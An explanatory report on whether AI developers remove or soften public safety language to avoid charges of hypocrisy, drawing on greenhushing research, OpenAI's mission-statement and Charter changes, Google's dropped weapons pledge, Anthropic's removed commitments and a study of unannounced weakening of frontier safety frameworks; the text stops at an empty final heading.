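# Do AI developers drop safety language because they fear being called hypocrites?

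## What is greenhushing, and what would it look like at an AI developer?

Greenhushing is when a company deliberately understates its environmental work. The word plays on greenwashing, which means claiming better environmental conduct than a company's record supports. Developers of advanced AI make similar claims about safety, such as promising to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Some have since removed or softened this language in mission statements, published policies and public communications. The obvious explanation is that they care less about safety than they did. Greenhushing is another possible explanation. In that case, a developer continues its safety work but promises less because it has concluded that, after an accident, a company that promised safety will suffer more than one that promised nothing.

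Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define greenwashing as performing poorly on the environment while communicating positively about it. In one of their examples, LG Electronics sold refrigerators under Energy Star, a US government-backed label for energy-efficient appliances, but ten of the models carried wrong energy figures and fell short of the standard. General Electric advertised its environmental work in a campaign called Ecomagination while it lobbied against new clean-air requirements. The General Electric case is the closer parallel to AI, because the claim was about the company as a whole and the contrary evidence was its political conduct. Safety-washing is the same overclaiming about the safety of AI systems or of their developer.

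The standard reference on greenhushing is *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016), a study of 31 small accommodation businesses in the Peak District, a national park in England. All of them held a local environmental certificate, and auditors had visited each one to check its account of its practices. The researchers then searched the businesses' websites for the same practices. Of 1,389 statements in the audits, 407 (roughly 30%) appeared online. One owner was happy to try new sustainability practices but not to publish them, because few people look for green holidays.

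Font and colleagues list fear of looking hypocritical among the motives for greenhushing, but the owners they quote talk mostly about their guests, who might feel lectured or take "eco" to mean lower quality. Five-star businesses published 40% of their practices and three-star businesses 12%, whereas one might expect the most upmarket places to say least if fear of exposure had driven the silence.

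Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022), in *Why companies might under-communicate their efforts for sustainable development*, sort companies' reasons for greenhushing into four groups. Some firms do not realise that their work is worth mentioning, and others do it for its own sake and see no need to advertise. Some worry that customers will suspect a greener product of working less well, and others want to avoid scrutiny and the charge of hypocrisy. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing*, which describes Australian firms that hold carbon-neutral certificates but do not advertise them, adds shareholder lawsuits, political backlash and lack of customer interest.

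Of the motives for greenhushing, only the wish to avoid a charge of hypocrisy matches the explanation proposed for AI developers. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) use the term "strategic silence" for withholding a true and favourable claim to avoid looking hypocritical. The term is narrower than greenhushing because it specifies the company's motive as well as its behaviour.

Such a company fears a hypocrisy penalty, which is the extra loss a firm suffers after an incident because it had claimed to be good in that respect. In Medical Xpress (2017), a science news site, the psychologist Jillian Jordan gives the example of an environmentalist co-worker whom you catch leaving his lights on. Many people leave their lights on and nobody minds, but he looks worse than they do because of what he had said about other people's habits.

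Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues (2017) propose in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that condemning others signals one's own virtue, and that people resent hypocrites because this signal is false. In their experiments, condemning a behaviour persuaded observers of the speaker's virtue more effectively than directly claiming to behave well. Observers also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their morals. If the result carries over to companies, a developer that calls its rivals reckless risks more resentment if it falls short than one that only calls its own products safe. The experiments tested judgements of individuals, though, and a company's losses depend on customers, investors and regulators, who also consider other things.

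For a company, the hypocrisy penalty is the extra loss it suffers after a failure because it had earlier made claims about safety. Suppose a developer's model causes an accident and 130 business customers leave. If 100 would have left had the developer never mentioned safety, the penalty is 30 customers, though only the 130 can be observed. Earlier claims could also reduce the loss. If only 80 customers left because years of good conduct had earned the developer some goodwill, its claims reduced the loss by 20. This effect is called reputational insurance. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Reputation Insurance* (Peloza, 2005) applied the idea to companies' social programmes.

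### Talk and practice

Delmas and Burbano sort companies on two scales, how well they perform and how much they say about it. Font and colleagues later wrote greenhushing into the box for firms that perform well and say little. With the AI equivalents added, the grid looks like this:

| | Weak practice | Strong practice |
|---|---|---|
| **High talk** | Greenwashing; for AI, safety-washing | A good record, openly advertised |
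| **Low talk** | A poor record and no claims about it | Greenhushing; for AI, safety work that the developer keeps quiet about |

A company can become a greenwasher in two ways. It can keep promoting its environmental record while its performance slips, or it can start promoting its record when its performance is already poor. Delmas and Burbano focus on communication and treat performance as fixed, which is sensible because a firm can change its communications faster than its factories. That simplification doesn't carry over to an AI developer that deletes a safety phrase, because outsiders want to know whether the developer's practice changed too.

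Low talk is also hard to establish. Falchi and colleagues point out that a firm may be silent towards customers but open with its business partners. An AI developer might likewise remove a slogan from its home page but keep publishing technical reports about the same tests. Silence alone also doesn't show that a firm is greenhushing. In *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan examined 300 UK hotels and found no sustainability information on 62% of their websites, but some of those hotels may have had nothing to report. In the Peak District study, the audits distinguished businesses that understated their efforts from those that had made none.

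Even with data on practice, the verdict can depend on the measure used. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) measured the gap between "talk" and "walk" at 200 large European companies by comparing a score for environmental disclosure with emissions intensity. Being in a leading stock index was the strongest predictor of a wide gap, but that effect disappeared when they used another agency's disclosure score for the same companies. Emissions can be measured in tonnes, but AI safety has no agreed unit, so an outsider placing a developer on the grid has to rely on particular practices that can be checked.

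### Where AI developers make safety claims

The claims that are easiest to check are usually in a developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy on testing its most capable models and on what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, under different titles. A typical framework lists capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It sets a threshold for each capability and describes how to test whether a model has reached it. If a model has, the framework calls for measures such as stronger security around the model, restrictions on who may use it, or a delay in releasing it. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and developers can revise their own.

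Safety language also appears in several other places. Mission statements, such as the one OpenAI reports in its US tax filings, are short and general. Marketing pages and launch announcements describe particular products. Executives make promises in interviews, essays and testimony to legislators, often in stronger terms than their companies' policies. Legal filings, such as the documents a company gives investors before it sells shares, carry more risk for the people who sign them, because misleading statements can lead to lawsuits.

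What a deletion means depends largely on what was deleted. Delmas and Burbano cite a list of greenwashing signs that begins with "fluffy language", words such as "eco-friendly" that have no clear meaning. "Responsible AI" is often such a phrase, so readers can infer little about a developer's conduct from its removal. If a developer deletes a commitment to run a given test before every release, readers lose something they could have checked.

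### Three readings of a deleted phrase

A hypothetical developer's website has said for two years, "Outside experts test every one of our models for dangerous capabilities before release." The company then removes the sentence without explanation. It could have done so for at least three reasons.

The deletion may be strategic silence. In that case, outside experts still test every model with as much time and access as before, but the company's lawyers and press officers fear the headlines if a tested model does serious harm. The developer has moved straight down the grid, from advertised to unadvertised good practice. To show greenhushing, an outsider would need evidence that the testing continued, such as dated reports by the testers on releases before and after the deletion. To show strategic silence, the outsider would also need evidence of motive, such as internal messages or an account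 from someone involved in the decision, because the company might instead have cut the sentence in a redesign.

It may instead be a retreat, in which the company weakens both the wording and the practice behind it. In that case, the company has decided that outside testing takes too long and cut the sentence to avoid breaking its promise. The signs would be a model released without outside tests, testers who report that they lost access or were given days instead of weeks, or a smaller testing budget. A retreat is easy to miss if the wording goes first and the practice follows six months later, because an outsider who checks only the next release will find the tests intact and wrongly conclude that the company has merely gone quiet.

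The deletion may also be a correction. Suppose the sentence was never true, because outside experts had tested only two of the company's last five models. Someone noticed, and the company removed the claim without changing what it does. On the grid, it has moved from safety-washing to a weak record with no claims attached. To recognize this case, an outsider has to find out how many models the experts had tested while the sentence was still up. A developer could also correct itself by having outside experts test all five models, which would be better, though it might delay releases.

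A company that fears being called a hypocrite might remove safety language to correct an exaggerated claim, or to keep quiet about safety work it still does. A company that has overclaimed has more reason to fear the charge than one that has kept its word. So a leaked memo in which executives worry about looking hypocritical would not show which had happened unless it was compared with the company's testing record. A single edit can also do both. For example, a company might remove its language about outside testing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, while continuing the biological weapons tests and dropping the cyberattack tests.

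### The claim as a chain

The proposition that developers drop safety language because they fear charges of hypocrisy bundles together four claims:

1. A penalty exists. After an incident, a developer that had promised safety loses more than it would have lost without the promise.
2. Developers expect it. The people who decide on the wording believe that such a penalty awaits them.
3. The expectation changes their wording. They cut or soften a phrase because of that belief, and would otherwise have kept it.
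4. Outsiders lose something when the phrase goes.

A real penalty for hypocrisy can't explain a change in wording if the people who edit the website have never thought about it, but executives' fear of a penalty would be enough to change the wording even if no penalty existed. Some of the evidence that promises attract trouble is about attention from activists rather than losses. Delmas and Burbano describe campaigners against salmon farming who singled out the supermarket chain Safeway because it had promoted itself as environmentally responsible. The campaigners turned its slogan "Ingredients for Life" into a newspaper advertisement headed "Ingredients for Extinction". The case shows that a claim can draw activists towards a company, but not that Safeway lost more than a silent competitor would have.

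The link between expecting to be called a hypocrite and changing the wording has the most rival explanations, since lawsuits, politics and indifferent customers could all lead to the same edit. Fear of the charge also doesn't by itself explain why a developer would delete a promise instead of qualifying it, for example by changing "every model" to "most models". One possible reason is that people who admit to moral nuance fare even worse than hypocrites, as Huppert and colleagues report in a summary of their research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. If audiences treat companies the same way, a hedged promise could do a developer more harm than a broken one, and saying nothing would look safer. But Jordan and colleagues found that hypocrites who openly admitted to the conduct they condemned escaped harsh judgement, which suggests that openly admitting past lapses might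 serve a developer better than silence.

Burbano told Columbia Business School that once firms report their environmental data, watchdog groups "have something to hold them to". A published safety commitment gives journalists, regulators and a developer's own staff the same leverage, which they lose when the developer goes quiet. Silence can also weaken the pressure on competitors, as Carlos and Lewis argue in LSE Business Review, because good practices spread partly by comparison, and companies can't compare themselves with a practice they haven't heard of. If the invented developer deletes a true sentence about outside testing, readers lose a commitment they could have enforced, at least by embarrassing the company. They are better off without a false one, but unless the company explains the edit, they don't learn that three of its last five models had no outside testing.

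## Which safety words have left mission statements and public pages?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and for every year since 2016 it has described its mission on Form 990, the annual return that US charities normally file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). From 2016 to 2023, the description always included an aim to build, or help build, safe AI. On the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the whole description was "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

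### Nine tax forms

The news organisation ProPublica hosts the nine forms on a page titled *Openai Inc*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, copied the mission text out of each one and lined up the versions:

| Tax year | Safety wording in the mission | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | First version |
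| 2018, 2019 | The same | OpenAI cut a passage about sharing its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | The same | "humanity as a whole" became "humanity" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Building safe AI became OpenAI's own goal |
| 2022, 2023 | The same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | OpenAI added "safely" |
| 2024 | None | One sentence replaced the whole text |

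That makes six versions and five changes. The press count of six changes comes from Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, who seems to have counted the original version as a change. More importantly, she writes that every earlier filing contained the word "safely", but her own list of the wordings has it only in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's return for 2020 confirms the list, since it contains "safe AI technology" but not "safely".

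OpenAI removed a reference to safe AI that had been there from the start, but the word "safely" was added only later. OpenAI usually completes the form in mid-November of the following year (on 15 November 2021 for 2020, for example, and on 13 November 2024 for 2023), so "safely" probably entered the record in late 2023 and lasted about two years.

Safety language also remained elsewhere in the form. After the mission, each return describes the year's work. The 2023 description contains "safe" or "safety" three times. The 2024 description is longer and contains "safe", "safely" or "safety" eleven times, mostly because it covers a new Safety and Security Committee, grants for safety research and papers on red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). One sentence mentions building AI "that safely benefits humanity", the phrase OpenAI had just cut from the mission.

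OpenAI added many safety claims to a document that its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed under penalty of perjury. A company anxious to avoid such claims would be unlikely to do that. But the added passages mostly report work already done, whereas the old mission line stated an aim. OpenAI could have decided to promise less while still listing what it had achieved.

### A promise withdrawn, or an older slogan adopted?

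The new mission sentence was about seven years old when OpenAI put it on its tax form. OpenAI used it in its Charter, a statement of principles that The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described as new in April 2018. In April 2024 it was on the company's website, on a page called *Our vision for the future of AGI*. It was also the charitable purpose in OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, its founding legal document, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which former employees and outside experts opposed the company's restructuring. Even the 2020 tax form had a version of it further down, which gave OpenAI's mission as developing AGI "that benefits humanity".

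For years, OpenAI had a short mission on its website and a longer one on its tax form, and in 2025 it changed the form to match the website. This explanation fits the record better than the idea that OpenAI had just stopped considering safety part of its mission.

The edit is still meaningful. In the Charter, the sentence after the mission commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and a later section is headed "Long-term safety". In 2024, the website had a similar line under the mission. OpenAI could have copied the Charter's next sentence onto the tax form too, but the form has nothing after the mission sentence. Someone who reads only the form learns that AGI should benefit everyone, but has to look elsewhere for any aim to make it safe.

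OpenAI's old text committed it to "responsibly deploy" its technology. Critics could quote that phrase when a product went wrong, but it is closer to a vague label like "eco-friendly" than to a specific promise, such as outside testing before every release, so it is debatable how much readers lost when it was removed.

### Ebrahim's reading and OpenAI's reply

Few people noticed the edit for three months. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, brought it to wider attention in an essay that the university republished as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, carried the essay on 15 February 2026, two days after Willison's post.

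Ebrahim pointed out that the same edit also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in all eight earlier forms. He also cited a report by the technology newsletter Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. In his view, the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI is putting its profits ahead of the safety of its products.

The strongest support for this reading is OpenAI's restructuring. Late in 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, money that would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation still files the tax form, so the deleted words belonged to the nonprofit, not the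 company that sells ChatGPT.

The restructuring gives an obvious reason to drop the phrase about financial return, since the nonprofit's main asset was now a stake in a company that needed to attract shareholders. The reason for dropping "safely" is less obvious, but it may have been to make the legal documents consistent. In a December 2024 post, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed making its mission the official public benefit of the new company. Lawyers drafting that structure would have preferred one wording throughout, and the short sentence was already in the Articles.

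Ebrahim reports that the agreement with California also lets a safety committee of the Foundation's board require OpenAI to reduce risks, which could include halting a release. On safety and security questions, the board of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not financial issues. These new terms are more specific than anything in the old mission line, but Ebrahim objects that the mission they refer to no longer mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. A company that simply wanted fewer safety obligations would not have chosen these terms, although OpenAI needed the attorneys general to agree and may have had little choice.

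Neither Ebrahim nor Gioino reports any explanation from OpenAI of the new tax form. Gioino reports that OpenAI "addressed the changes" and quotes it as saying that it had rephrased its mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". But that passage concerns a change that OpenAI dates to 2019, and it comes from the December 2024 post, which OpenAI published almost eleven months before Altman signed the form. Both writers also quote the post's statement that the mission requires "advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact" as evidence that OpenAI still talks about safety. Because the post predates the edit, it can't show what OpenAI was willing to say afterwards.

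The timing doesn't establish the motive either. Altman signed the form on 17 November 2025, weeks after the restructuring, but OpenAI files at that time every year. He signed the old wording in November 2024, so the company probably decided to change it at some point in the year between, while it was negotiating its new structure.

Ebrahim and Gioino also discuss the edit alongside lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and assisted suicide. Neither gives the filing dates. Lawyers defending such cases might well have disliked a mission statement with "safely" in it. But deleting the word from one form would have given them little protection, because plaintiffs can still quote the eight earlier forms, which anyone can download, and the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

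### The promise to stop competing

A later change at OpenAI removed a much more specific commitment, a pledge in the 2018 Charter about a race to build AGI. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's example of when the pledge might apply was a project with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

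On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission sentence but omits the Charter's pledge, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that there will be "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI could meet that expectation by joining a working group, whereas the Charter's pledge would have required it to give up its own race for AGI.

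"Safe" and "safety" appear eight times in the Charter and three times in the new principles, which are more than twice as long. Altman keeps some commitments, writing that OpenAI needs to make safe systems, prevent catastrophic harm and err on the side of caution when uncertain. He also calls the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry", so the tone may be gentler partly because he thinks some of the old fears were wrong.

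OpenAI published the principles, and Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Yet he didn't mention the missing pledge, which makes this a silent revision, meaning a material change to a published commitment that the developer doesn't identify in its own account of the revision. OpenAI may not have withdrawn the pledge, since it left the Charter online. But when OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda that June, it introduced its work with the mission and the five new principles.

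The pledge is also hard to place on the grid of talk and practice. If a developer stops mentioning its outside tests, the testers would still know whether the tests continue. But OpenAI has never announced that a rival had met the Charter's condition, so there is no practice to compare with the pledge. If the company has quietly decided that it would never step aside, outsiders won't find out until a rival is close to AGI.

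The Decoder, an AI news site, suggests that the new document was partly an indirect answer to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed the deal on 28 February 2026, after its rival Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. Desmarais reports that some ChatGPT users switched to Anthropic's Claude in protest. The criticism could explain why Altman wrote about concentrated power and public scrutiny, but it doesn't explain why the pledge disappeared.

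### Google's list of things it would not do

By 4 February 2025, Google had removed a list headed "Applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. The list was still in an archived copy from 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google drew up the principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify targets. DatacenterDynamics reports that the list ruled out weapons and other technologies meant mainly to injure people or directly help others do so, surveillance that breached international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violated international law and human rights.

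In place of its 2018 list of prohibited uses, Google promised "responsible development and deployment" with "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A journalist who learned that Google was building a targeting system could have shown that it had broken the 2018 list. Under the new text, the company could reply that the system had appropriate human oversight.

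Google also made a silent revision, because it announced its new principles without mentioning the promises it had removed (AFP in Daily Sabah, *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*, 2025). The announcement was a blog post published the same day, with a section called "Updating AI Principles" that opened by noting how rapidly the technology had evolved since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025). When Bloomberg asked about the deletion, a spokesperson sent the same post (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). US senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to Google that the closest the post came to acknowledging the change was a commitment to pursue AI responsibly, which his office called "vague language".

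The post gives a reason for the new direction but not for the deletion. The Verge quotes Google as citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and arguing that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". Google made the revision weeks after its chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, a connection that Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) made in its headline.

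Google's removal of its weapons pledge is a poor candidate for strategic silence. Google justified the change by appealing to national security. A company that still refused weapons work and merely feared the embarrassment of a slip wouldn't do that. The change looks more like a retreat from a restriction, or possibly a late correction to match what Google was already doing. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Wired article about Google seeking Pentagon work again, so the company's practice may have begun to change years before the words did. Telling which would require Google's military contracts, and companies don't usually publish those in full. The pledge was also about who may use AI and for what. Critics of safety language often group such pledges with promises about testing and dangerous capabilities, where the pressures on a developer may be quite different.

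### Anthropic's missing commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including sharing information about managing AI risks and researching bias. In early 2025, Anthropic removed its list of these commitments from its website's transparency page without announcing the change or replacing the list. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal, and TechCrunch reported it in March 2025. Anthropic then said it remained committed to the promises and would add a section to the page to prevent confusion.

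If Anthropic's account is accurate, this deletion is the closest of these edits to greenhushing, because the company kept doing the work after it stopped advertising the promise. The evidence that it did is Anthropic's own statement, made only after someone noticed the deletion. Even if Anthropic kept every commitment, it might have removed the page for reasons other than fear of being called hypocritical, since the page associated it with the previous administration and a new one had taken office about six weeks earlier.

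Anthropic's official documents have changed less than OpenAI's. Willison looked for Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's mission statements and found the documents "much less interesting". Anthropic's most disputed revision was to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a detailed frontier safety framework rather than a mission statement or web page.

### Has safety gone from the marketing?

These edits don't show that AI developers talk less about safety in general. Each was found by someone comparing two versions of a document they had a reason to look at. A claim about marketing as a whole would require counting safety words across product pages, launch announcements and advertisements over several years. Willison, Ebrahim and the journalists who covered Google and OpenAI didn't do that.

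People also notice deletions more readily than additions. OpenAI added "safely" in the 2022 form, but this drew so little attention that in February 2026 a reporter listed the wordings in order and still wrote that the word had always been there. News stories about edited web pages will therefore make developers seem to drop safety language faster than they do.

A proper count would also depend heavily on which documents it included. At OpenAI, mentions of safety fell from eight in the Charter to three in the 2026 principles, but rose from three to eleven between the descriptions of the year's work in the last two tax forms. In both tallies, a pledge to stop competing counts the same as the name of a committee, so a useful count would have to separate promises about future conduct from descriptions of past work. For product marketing, it would also have to record what a customer saw on a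 given date, since companies often rewrite their product pages and rarely keep the old versions public.

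## Have the detailed safety policies been weakened, and were readers told?

Frontier safety frameworks are easier to compare over time than product pages, because developers label each version and usually publish some explanation of what they changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared old and new versions from seven developers and checked how many of the changes each developer had mentioned. Most changes to existing commitments weakened them, and readers could not have identified most of the changes from the developers' own accounts.

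### How Zhu counted

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. The collection has 43 copies, including nine that a developer had replaced with a different text without changing the version label. Seven of the developers have issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of their revisions: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company.

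A commitment here is any statement in which the developer ties itself, even loosely, to a practice. "We will test every model" and "we may consult outside experts" both count. Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also listed new commitments.

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how firmly the developer is bound, what it must disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone does not count. From firmest to weakest, Zhu ranks commitments as "will", "aim to", "may" and recommendations, so replacing "we will share our results" with "we may share our results" would be a material weakening. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is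 also material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu counts a change as announced if that reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. A change is partly announced if the reader would learn what kind of commitment was involved but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader can't tell whether the reviews became more or less frequent. A change is silent if an account exists but the reader would find no hint of the change in it.

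The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its Frontier Safety Framework when it moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in September 2025. It announced 8 of them, mentioned 11 vaguely and did not mention the other 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the vaguely mentioned ones, is therefore 75% (24 of 32). The lenient rate, which counts only the 13 that the company did not mention, is 41% (13 of 32).

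### How much went unannounced

Developers published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The table gives Zhu's figures for each revision. Its last column shows the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakened |
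|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

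xAI is missing because it published no account of any of its four revisions, and Zhu gives such revisions no rate. That is generous to xAI. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate for all twelve revisions would be 71%.

Across all twelve, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, but the share is still 70% without those mixed cases. Developers also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so a framework can get longer even as its existing commitments are weakened.

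New commitments count as material changes, so the 64% silent revision rate includes any promises that developers added but did not list, as well as weakenings. Of the 392 changes, 130 (33%) were weakenings that a reader could not have identified from the developer's account. For 61 of those (16% of the total), the account gave no hint of this.

Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference is the most important result for explaining why safety language disappears, but it is less solid than the overall rate. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Developers left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but when they did mention a weakening, they were more often vague about it.

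The gap also depends heavily on one revision. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it announced 8 of its 10 strengthenings but none of its 6 weakenings. Without that revision, the strict figures would be 69% and 59%. Zhu's significance test for the gap treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one changelog and probably the same few authors. Zhu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that this makes the test look more precise than it is.

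Longer explanations did not mean fewer silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long by Zhu's count, yet two thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 has 358 words and the lowest rate of silent changes of the eight on that reading. A redline, which is a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked, does reveal the changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions. Zhu traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it showed all five material changes. Readers of Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision would have missed two of the five. Readers of a redline still have to work out which of the marked edits matter.

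Some edits never reach a changelog because the developer doesn't present them as a revision. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with a different text still labelled version 1.1. The original applied to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but Meta deleted "match or" from the replacement. A reader who had downloaded the framework in February would have had no reason to download it again. Zhu's rates exclude swaps like this because they cover only labelled versions.

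### How far to trust the figures

Zhu designed the rules, coded the changes and settled the disputed cases alone. All the other coders were versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's own two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the headline rates. One version of Claude assisted with the first pass and then repeated it three times. Fresh copies recoded the 249 disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Anthropic's results, 56% and 67%, are close to the average, so they don't suggest favouritism, but models from one company may share blind spots. Zhu has published the documents and the coding sheet, so someone else could check the work by hand.

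The models' ratings matched Zhu's almost perfectly on which changes were material, but much less well on which ones the developer had announced. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two outside models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. That distinction hardly affects the lenient rate, but the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on it.

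The lenient rate is less stable than the strict one. It was 53% in an earlier round of coding and fell to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and decided that many supposedly silent changes had been partly announced. The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The finding that readers could fully identify about a third of the changes is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of how many others the developers hinted at.

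The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a developer loosens three promises in one section and its changelog mentions only one, Zhu counts two silent changes. Counting by section instead gives 49% on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. There is nothing to compare these numbers with, because nobody has measured how fully banks or airlines report changes to their published policies. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since whoever writes a changelog may simply be most interested in the new parts.

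### Three clauses, before and after

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that speed up AI research at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September the company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders now have neither a number nor a period to measure against. The company might reply that 2x was only an example, and Zhu's rules exempt changes to examples that leave the rule intact, but the 2020-2024 baseline was not an example.

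In February, the same sentence covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. The September version also dropped "can or." Read literally, the old wording put a model over the threshold as soon as tests showed it could double the speed of research. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only after someone has used it that way and progress has sped up. This may be the bigger loss, because the policy is meant to give warning.

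In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Version 2, from April 2025, leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it thinks this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". None of the twelve numbered items in the changelog OpenAI published with version 2 covers this change. If OpenAI denied a government institute access to its next model, the institute could have pointed to a broken promise under the first version, but under version 2 OpenAI could answer that it hadn't considered the testing necessary.

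At the end of 2025, xAI's framework allowed a model to be released only if it had a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe. By June 2026, xAI had replaced this with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk, incorporating a margin of security". The old standard was lax, since a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would have met it, though anyone could run the test and check. The new criteria may be stricter, but people outside xAI can't tell.

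Developers did announce some weakenings that were far more embarrassing than the ones they left out. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and its changelog for version 2 lists the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI listed a new clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. So the omissions don't look like a systematic effort to hide the worst changes. Some of them, such as OpenAI's on external access, concern details that a company could leave out through carelessness.

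### What Anthropic removed in 2026

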